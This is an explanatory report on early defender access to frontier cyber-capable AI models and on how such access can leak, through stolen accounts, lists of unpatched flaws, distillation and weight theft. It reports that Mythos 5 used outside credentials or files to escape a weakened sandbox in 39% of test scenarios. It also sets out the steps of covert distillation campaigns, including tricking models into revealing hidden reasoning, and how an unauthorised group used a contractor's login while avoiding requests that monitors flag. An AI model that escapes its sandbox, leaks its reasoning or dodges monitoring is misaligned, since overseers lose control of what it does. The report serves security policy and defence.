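# Widening early defender access to frontier AI models, and the risk of leaks

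## What is privileged defender access, and why is it kept narrow at first?

Privileged defender access is an arrangement in which an AI developer lets selected defenders, called recipients, use a model for cybersecurity work when the public has no access to it or only a more restricted form. Recipients can be organisations or individuals. The aim is for them to fix their software before attackers have an equally capable tool. The arrangement applies to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. In April 2026 these included Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic trained but did not put on general sale. The two main examples of such access, both from 2026, are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

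### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it misbehave, for example by crashing, giving up data or running the outsider's own code. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the mistake. An attacker needs to find vulnerabilities and build exploits, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. A defender needs to find vulnerabilities to know what to repair, and often wants to build exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

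Defenders and attackers therefore make much the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone trying to break in. A table in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) pairs other defensive tasks with the attacks they assist. Penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's consent, can help intruders target their attacks, and a system that writes patches and tests can also write malware. A filter based only on the request cannot reliably separate these cases, so developers have begun to consider who is asking.

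Mythos Preview made the problem acute. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested it. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. The procedure is the same whoever owns the program. The researchers used it to find a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000.

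Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which help with both patching and exploiting flaws. Exploiting improved more. Working from flaws already found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a further barrier that a real attacker would have to get past. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this exploit-building ability as one of the primary reasons for choosing Glasswing over a general release.

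The developer ran these tests on its own product, and the researchers concede that some claims are hard to verify because they are not disclosing unpatched flaws. Outside evaluators also found a large gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Some security experts are less impressed. They argue that many flaws AI tools identify are neither new nor easy to exploit, according to the Axios article *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

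### What a head start buys

A capable model can find a flaw in hours, but removing it from every system that runs the software takes much longer. The finder reports the flaw to the maintainer, the company or project that writes and patches the software, and by custom often waits 90 days before publishing details, as Mosk explains. The maintainer writes and tests a fix. The operators, who run the software, must then install the fix, and they test it first because a bad update can do as much damage as an intruder. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities its researchers had found.

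Attackers don't have to wait for a flaw to be repaired, and the repair can even help them, because a published fix shows which lines of code changed and so where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw's public catalogue number and the code change that fixed it into a working exploit without help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. If attackers and defenders received such a model at the same time, attackers would be ready first in many cases. If defenders receive it some months earlier, they can work through the backlog of repairs while attackers still have weaker tools. Once a fix is installed everywhere, attackers who later get a similar model cannot use it to exploit that flaw, but the head start does not protect operators until they install the fix.

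The argument for keeping access narrow at first is about a transition period, since the added risk from these models may be temporary. When engineers first ran fuzzers (tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for a crash) at large scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, because defenders can use them to fix bugs before new code ships. They expect the short run to be turbulent, and acknowledge that attackers could gain the advantage if developers release such models carelessly.

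The exclusive window is the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Ee and Kraprayoon use "adaptation buffer", a term from earlier researchers, for much the same idea, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "defender's window". For Mythos Preview, the window opened before the announcement of 7 April 2026, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

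No developer can keep the window open indefinitely, because rival or open models catch up. The window's natural close is the date when this would end it without a leak. Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's involvement, refusals or monitoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that such open-weight models have lagged about eight months behind the frontier. Mosk reports that the UK institute found two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

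If those lags are counted from 7 April, the window for Mythos Preview would close naturally between August and December 2026. This estimate is loose because averages over past models may not hold for one that was unusually far ahead. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in June, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. An equally strong model from a rival developer would not close the window if that developer also kept it from attackers.

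### The two programs at launch

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, counting itself. Four were large software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three made chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sold security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Under the terms set out in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were to use the model defensively, on their own systems and on open-source code, for tasks such as searching for vulnerabilities and penetration testing. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants' use of the model, gave $4 million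 to open-source groups for security work, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Partners had hosted access: they used the model over a network while the weights stayed on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines. Anthropic offered this access through its own interface and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A recipient with hosted access can send code to the model and read the answers, but it does not get a copy of the model, and the developer can end its access.

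Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to eventually let users deploy models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Access was thus restricted partly because those safeguards were unfinished. The restriction also reflected who the first partners were. Mosk notes that all twelve are headquartered in the United States and that they include some of the largest producers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment. A short list of such firms reaches a large share of the world's computers. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products had no access, and terms that predated Glasswing barred companies under Chinese or Russian control.

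OpenAI had started earlier and took a different approach. On 5 February 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that it also sold to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that this was the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and had set up automated monitors for suspicious activity, but it accepted that both would sometimes obstruct honest security work. Trusted Access reduces these obstacles for defenders who verify their identity. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, writes that individuals do this with a photograph of a government-issued identity document, which an outside company, Persona, processes. OpenAI still forbade verified users from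 stealing data, building or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorisation. It also committed $10 million in credits to defensive teams through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which has a separate application process.

For teams that needed more, OpenAI offered invite-only access to permissive versions of its models, which refuse fewer cybersecurity requests than the public versions. An early example is GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026) describes as a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be "cyber-permissive". Axios reports that it went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, after some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate questions. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking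 behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block exploit generation and penetration testing.

At launch, Anthropic chose Glasswing's recipients and gave them a model that nobody outside the program could use. Most members of OpenAI's Trusted Access applied to join and got fewer refusals from a model already on the market. An impostor in Glasswing would therefore have gained a capability that no public model matched, while one in OpenAI's basic tier is only refused less often. Both companies have since enlarged their programs, with Anthropic adding roughly 150 organisations in June 2026.

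### Who the recipients are

Software maintainers were at the centre of Glasswing from the start. When Microsoft or a Linux Foundation project fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the software can get the fix. Security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to many customers and can build what they learn into their products. Operators of infrastructure (banks, hospitals, water and power companies) mostly run software that others wrote, so they depend on the maintainers for patches and then have to install them. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Governments both operate systems and protect other people's. OpenAI also admits independent researchers, who may find flaws in anyone's code.

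The first lists were mostly maintainers and vendors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, notes in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that federal agencies and infrastructure operators appeared less involved in either program. In April OpenAI was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies. By November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, it was supplying NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

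*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report that Ee and Kraprayoon wrote with colleagues a year before Glasswing, offers another way to sort candidates, by how critical and how mature they are. Maturity covers both an organisation's own security and its ability to put an AI tool to work. A large operating-system developer, a "keystone defender" in the report's terms, is both critical and mature. A skilled independent researcher is mature but not critical, and can still strengthen software that others depend on. Many infrastructure operators are critical but immature. They are the difficult cases, because a successful attack on one could do great harm, but it may struggle to use the model well or to guard its access.

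### The dilemma

A leak happens when access, weights, outputs or findings get from the developer or a recipient to people who should not have them. A serious enough leak ends the period of exclusive access early. The developer can leak even if it has no recipients, and each recipient adds its own staff, accounts and suppliers as possible sources. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al.) warns that defenders with access to the strongest capabilities will themselves become valuable targets. Glasswing had a case of unauthorised access in the month it launched.

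Each added recipient therefore finds and fixes flaws that would otherwise have waited, for as long as the window stays open, but its access also raises the chance that the window closes early. The benefit depends on what that recipient can repair and for whom, while an early close harms all the defenders. Suppose the window would otherwise have closed in December, but attackers use one recipient's stolen credentials to get the model in August. Every other recipient loses four months of its lead, however careful it has been, and so do the people who rely on its software.

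Refusing a candidate also carries risks. *Asymmetry by Design* uses the term "offensive overhang" for a situation in which defenders lack the latest capabilities while well-resourced projects, including those of hostile states, race ahead. Such states can steal a model or build their own, and a short list of recipients does not stop them from building one. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access divides organisations into haves and have-nots and makes a developer's claims about its model harder for outsiders to check. A hospital that the developer turns away still faces the natural close on the same date as everyone else. Whether it is safer by then depends on what the recipients upstream of it have fixed and whether it has installed their patches.

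## What can leak, and does each added recipient make it more likely?

How much each added recipient raises the chance of an early close depends on what could leak. An outsider could use the model through a borrowed or stolen account, or obtain a list of unpatched flaws the model has found. Knowledge of what the model can do may also spread. A rival developer could collect enough outputs to train its own model on them, and a thief could copy the weights. More recipients mean more accounts to steal and more places that store lists of flaws. Under hosted access, added recipients put the weights at little extra risk because they never hold a copy.

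| What escapes | Whom an attacker must compromise | Can anyone undo the loss? | Does the risk grow with recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an account | A recipient, its staff or its suppliers | Yes, by closing the account, but the attacker keeps whatever the model produced | Yes |
| Lists of unpatched flaws | A recipient, a software maintainer or the developer | Only by patching the flaws | Yes |
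| Knowledge of what the model can do | Nobody, if someone talks | No | Slightly |
| Outputs for distillation | Nobody, if fake accounts are enough; otherwise a recipient | The developer can stop the flow but cannot retrieve the outputs | Somewhat |
| Weights | The developer or a company that hosts the model | No | Mainly with hosting sites |

### Borrowed and stolen accounts

Anyone who gets into a recipient's account can use the model as the recipient does, with the same reduced refusals. An employee may lend a login to a contractor whom the developer never approved, or an intruder may steal an API key, the string of characters a program uses to identify itself to the developer's service. Keys can also be stolen from a recipient's suppliers. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group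 that steals data and demands payment for it. They took victims' AI keys from the victims' software vendors, and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. That key gave access to one of Anthropic's public models, but a key to a restricted model could be stolen in the same way.

Under hosted access, every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can look for unusual use and close the account. Noticing an intruder is harder than closing the account, because the intruder's work may resemble the recipient's own. The developer can also restore access later. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reports that Anthropic restored selected organisations' access to Mythos in June, after the government agreed.

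Closing a stolen account stops further use, but the thief keeps any flaws the model has already found and any exploits it has written. Three weeks is long enough to produce many of these, at the account owner's expense. However, the thief can use the model only while the account stays open, and other attackers don't get access unless the thief shares it. A stolen account therefore breaches the defenders' exclusive window but doesn't necessarily end it.

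Each new recipient brings its own staff, keys and suppliers, so the chance that somebody loses control of an account rises with the number of recipients. Their size matters too, because a bank that gives logins to hundreds of engineers has more accounts to protect than a two-person open-source project. The unauthorised access at Glasswing in April 2026 was this kind of leak. Even without a leak, a permissive version may act outside its assigned scope. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

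### Lists of flaws and knowledge of the model

Attackers who obtain a list of unpatched flaws do not need the model. The model's report on a flaw includes a demonstration exploit, so a thief learns where the flaw is and how to use it. Copies of the report may be in the recipient's bug tracker, the maintainer's inbox and the developer's own records. Criminals already look for this material. While preparing attacks on particular targets, one of the extortionists in Anthropic's report appeared to search submissions to HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report flaws to companies for a reward. The contents can be very sensitive. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026), Mythos found flaws in these systems, but it was unclear whether attackers could have exploited them immediately.

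The developer is unlikely to detect this kind of theft, because the list is on someone else's computer and copying it leaves the original in place. Even the owner may learn of the loss only when an attack begins. Patching the flaws makes the list useless against every system that has installed the fixes, so a long backlog makes a stolen list more useful to an attacker. At Glasswing's launch, maintainers had patched so few of the findings that almost every flaw on such a list would still have been exploitable.

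Each added recipient creates another list of flaws that could be stolen, but some lists would expose more than others. Glasswing's partners search their own systems and open-source code, so a theft from a hospital would mostly reveal weaknesses in that hospital's systems, while a theft from the maker of an operating system could expose everyone who runs it. The developer may hold the most dangerous list, since its researchers look for flaws across many projects. In each case the attacker would learn about particular flaws but not gain the ability to find more, so defenders elsewhere would keep their lead.

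Knowledge of what the model can do is harder to contain and less useful. Attackers can learn from it which kinds of target have become vulnerable, and rival developers can learn which skills are worth training for. It can leak without a break-in. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, covers a related leak. It lists 44 ways of obtaining the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, and warns that some of this know-how can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. But the developer's staff hold most of it, and recipients see only how the finished model performs. Developers publish much of that information themselves, so an added recipient has little left to reveal. Carlini and colleagues, for example, had already described Mythos Preview's exploits and how they tested it.

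### Outputs for distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The method has a mostly legitimate history, which Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces to work by Rich Caruana and his team in 2006. In 2019, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into one that was 40% smaller and kept 97% of its performance. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was telling customers how to distill its models. Developers object when a competitor distills their models covertly and without permission.

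Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, and its September threat report show how a covert campaign works:

1. The distiller obtains accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so AI companies there go through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. When Anthropic bans an account, the service opens another.
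2. The distiller sends large numbers of prompts aimed at a particular skill, such as coding. Each prompt looks ordinary, but variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.
3. It saves the answers and, if possible, the model's reasoning, which is the working that the model writes out before it answers. Developers hide or summarise this reasoning, so distillers try to trick the model into repeating it.
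4. It cleans the transcripts and trains the student on them. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer to each prompt more probable, and with enough examples the student also improves on prompts it has not met.
5. Some distillers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The teacher can write the tasks or do the scoring.

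The student can acquire the teacher's skill without its safeguards. It may also acquire skills that the distiller never asked about. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous cyber capabilities even when the transcripts contain little about hacking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, raises the same concern about ordinary coding help. OpenAI trained copies of the same student, some on what a customer can normally see (answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's use of tools) and others on the exact reasoning as well. Students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

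OpenAI began drawing attention to distillation in early 2025, around the time that DeepSeek released R1. By July of that year it had reportedly moved some of its technology to offline systems and restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, as TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* relates. In 2026 Anthropic published counts for individual companies:

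| Disclosure | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | (included above) |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | (included above) |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
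| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

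OpenAI disclosed a smaller case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. On 24 and 25 July, it saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests to try to extract hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI traced similar prompts to a cluster of over 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot.

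These request counts do not show how much ability the student models gained. OpenAI said the attempts it saw had not necessarily succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. The accusers also have their own interests, since they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns to support limits on chip exports to China.

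The American government backs the general charge. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since at least late 2024. Some of their details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

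So far, early-access recipients do not appear to have been a route for distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and every campaign it described since February had used models on general sale. Distillers hide by spreading their requests over thousands of false accounts, which is difficult in a program with a couple of hundred known members but becomes easier if a program admits many thousands of individuals.

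A recipient's account would nevertheless be attractive to a company trying to extract a model's cyber skills, because a permissive version would refuse less than the models Zhipu has already targeted. Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

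A thief also would not need to send the model any requests. A recipient that runs the model over large amounts of code accumulates transcripts, and an intruder could copy them from the recipient's servers, where the developer cannot see it happen. Ordinary users' transcripts are already traded. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that developers struggle to stop this because the original users were legitimate. Some stored transcripts have included hidden reasoning that their owners could not read, because OpenAI sends it to the customer's software in encrypted form. Distillers found that they could copy the encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and ask a model to write it out. OpenAI has since closed a pathway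 that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover it.

The newest defences mainly protect the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's first set of safeguards, but only 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both developers measured their own defences, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic does not know how long its measures will withstand new techniques. Such measures cannot hide the model's final answers, because defenders need them. Stolen transcripts would therefore still be usable for training, though less useful than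 before.

A developer that detects a distillation campaign can cut it off, sometimes within two hours, but it cannot retrieve the transcripts. If the distiller publishes the student model's weights, that copy of the skill stays available permanently. Distillation does damage more slowly than a stolen account because someone must first train the student, and the student may acquire only part of the ability. Distillation can also happen without any early-access recipients. The public Claude Fable 5.2 is built on the same model as Mythos 5.2, so a distiller may pick up related skills from it. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot took significant data from an earlier Fable model to train Kimi K3.

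### Weights

Theft of the weights would be the most serious leak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever holds them can strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The developer could not stop the thief by closing an account, and would have no record of what the thief did. If the thief passed the weights to other attackers, the defenders' period of exclusive access would end that day.

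In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND study that became a common reference for preventing the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The researchers considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system can probably stop. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), an SL1 system can stop amateurs, and an SL2 system can stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 systems can stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 systems can stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 systems can stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

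*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, a determined state might be able to steal the weights from the developer even if the model had no outside users. Work since 2024 has tried to narrow the gap. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking the computation behind a model's answers, to make covert theft of the weights take days or years instead of minutes or hours. That would give the developer time to catch the theft. Catching it in time matters more for weights than for an account, because nothing can be done once the weights are stolen. OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6 Astra include encrypting saved copies of the model, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

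The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep weights in "enclaves", isolated sub-networks that each occupy a single building. It would bar direct network connections between enclaves and limit outgoing data, making it hard to send the weights out. Users' requests and the model's answers could still cross the boundary, so a recipient could use a hosted model from outside the enclave. An intruder who took over the recipient's computers would gain only the ability to send requests. To steal the weights, the attacker would have to break into the machines that run the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes the attacker has already done this and must then move a very large amount of data out of the data centre.

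Adding recipients could still endanger the weights in some ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing as users and also host the model for others. The danger there comes from hosting, and would remain if their own security teams never used the model. Heavier use can also require more machines. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how developers spread this work over rented processors, shared data centres and distant locations, where the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. A few more organisations can probably share existing servers, but a foreign government that insists on hosting within its borders requires a new site.

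A more speculative risk is that an intruder could use a stolen account to go after the model's weights. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help. An intruder with access to such a model could use it to attack the developer's network or a cloud provider's. An added recipient could therefore increase the risk to the weights without ever holding them, but the intruder would have to succeed in this second, much harder break-in.

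A single installation on a government's classified network could add more to the risk of weight theft than giving many recipients access through a cloud service. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency uses Mythos and that Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers there. If an agency uses a model through a cloud service, the weights can stay where they are. If it runs the model on a classified network with no outside connection, it needs a copy, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use that copy or switch it off remotely. The copy's security then depends on the agency's buildings, staff and equipment. These may be better protected than the developer's, but they give foreign intelligence services another target. *AI Security Priorities* argues for dedicated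 hardware to protect weights in the most sensitive of these settings, where existing sealed areas within processors may not be secure enough.

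## Have early-access programs leaked before?

Outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and older programs for sharing software flaws in confidence have also leaked. None of the known leaks at Anthropic in 2026 began with a Glasswing recipient. The clearest case of a recipient leaking comes from Microsoft's program, which has given security companies advance details of flaws since 2008.

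### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch of Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day. Its source was an anonymous person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says that screenshots and a live demonstration supported this person's account. The demonstration makes it likely that the group could use the model, but most public information about how it did so still comes from the group itself.

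One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so had credentials. The group used these and information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to work out where the model was. Nobody had to break into Anthropic's network or copy the weights. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that gaining access had not required a sophisticated attack.

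The contractor worked for Anthropic, not for a Glasswing partner. Developers commonly hire outside firms to test their models, and would do so even if they gave no defenders early access. So the login the group used would probably have existed without Glasswing.

Anthropic confirmed few details. It told CBS News, in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access from one of its vendors' environments and had detected no breach beyond that environment. It did not say how many people had used the model or for how long. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, cites an Australian newspaper's observation that it was not clear which vendor was involved. Anthropic also did not confirm the source's most worrying claim, that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would mean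 that one contractor's login exposed much more than Mythos Preview.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the group. The Decoder reports that its members used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to Gizmodo, the source told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. They also had reason to avoid hacking tasks, which might have alerted Anthropic. These claims all come from the group itself. Anthropic could check them against its records of the account's requests, but it does not appear to have published any such check.

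If the account is accurate, no attacker gained the capability, so the breach did not end the defenders' head start. A criminal with the same login could have spent those two weeks collecting unpatched flaws.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when the story broke. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, points out that Anthropic can log and track use of its models, which should have let it stop the intruders. They may have gone unnoticed because the credentials were valid and a request for a simple website would not trigger a monitor that looks for hacking. To catch such a group, a developer would have to examine who is using an account, where they are using it from, and what they ask for.

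Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation. On 27 May, seven weeks after the access began, *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still separated known facts from unverified ones. The White House objected to wider access after the breach, but Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June.

Some security professionals took the episode as proof that wider access causes leaks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen and that each addition to the group made one more likely. He estimated that thousands of people across the first 40 or so companies probably had access. His reasoning is plausible, but this episode is a poor example of it because it involved one of Anthropic's own contractors.

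Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, since a random online forum had managed it. But the forum had an advantage, because one of its members already had a login. An intelligence service could recruit or deceive such a person, so Lindner may be right, but he offered no evidence that this had happened. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity for the model was effectively a challenge to get hold of it. If so, the number of people who try to get in depends on both how a developer advertises a restricted model and how many recipients it admits.

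### Leaks that begin with the developer

Anthropic had already leaked information about the model before it announced Glasswing. In March 2026, shortly before restricting the model on security grounds, it left draft materials in a database that anyone could open, and the magazine Fortune learned from them that the model existed. No recipient was involved. The drafts revealed what Anthropic had built, but not the model itself or any way to use it. Rivals and attackers got some warning, but the harm was probably small, since Anthropic described the model's abilities in far more detail on 7 April.

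TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* describes a third incident, in October. Cathedral, a start-up founded that year by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, broke into Anthropic's internal network in under twelve hours under the company's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Cathedral could read Slack messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. Anthropic said that the intruders had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but not users' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic closed their access the same day. Security researchers blamed poor basic security practices around third-party software rather than a sophisticated attack.

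Cathedral got no further than office systems, so the incident does not show that an intruder could have taken Mythos or its weights. But it was the second time in seven months that Anthropic's suppliers had been a weak point, first through a contractor's login and then through bought-in software.

### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

Software companies have shared unpatched flaws in confidence for decades, so they have a longer record than any AI early-access program. They share details of particular flaws, which is narrower than sharing a tool for finding new ones. But the people trusted with the secret are often the same in both cases, as are their reasons for leaking it.

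| Case | Who shared the secret | Time until it escaped | Source | Known damage | Change of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC drafts, 2003 | Makers of the affected products; no public total | Before the planned publication date | Never publicly identified | Flaws made public early; no attack traced to the leak | None publicly known |
| Microsoft, 2012 | Several dozen security companies | Within three days of the patch | A member, Hangzhou DPTech | Code for crashing unpatched computers made public | Member expelled, controls tightened |
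| Microsoft, 2021 (suspected) | About 80 security companies | Five days after Microsoft sent out code | Not established | Uncertain, since attacks had begun earlier | Review of the program |
| Microsoft, 2025 (suspected) | Roughly 100 security companies | 13 days after the first notice | Not established | Over 400 victims, most of them after the patch | No advance code for firms in some countries |
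| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | At least seven large companies; no full count | Seven months, six days before the planned date | Public patches and press reports | No known attacks; outsiders caught unprepared | Written procedure for Linux in 2019 |

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) exists because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Each month, Microsoft gives makers of antivirus and similar products technical details of the flaws between a day and about two weeks before it publishes the patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Members sign a confidentiality agreement, and companies that sell attack tools cannot join.

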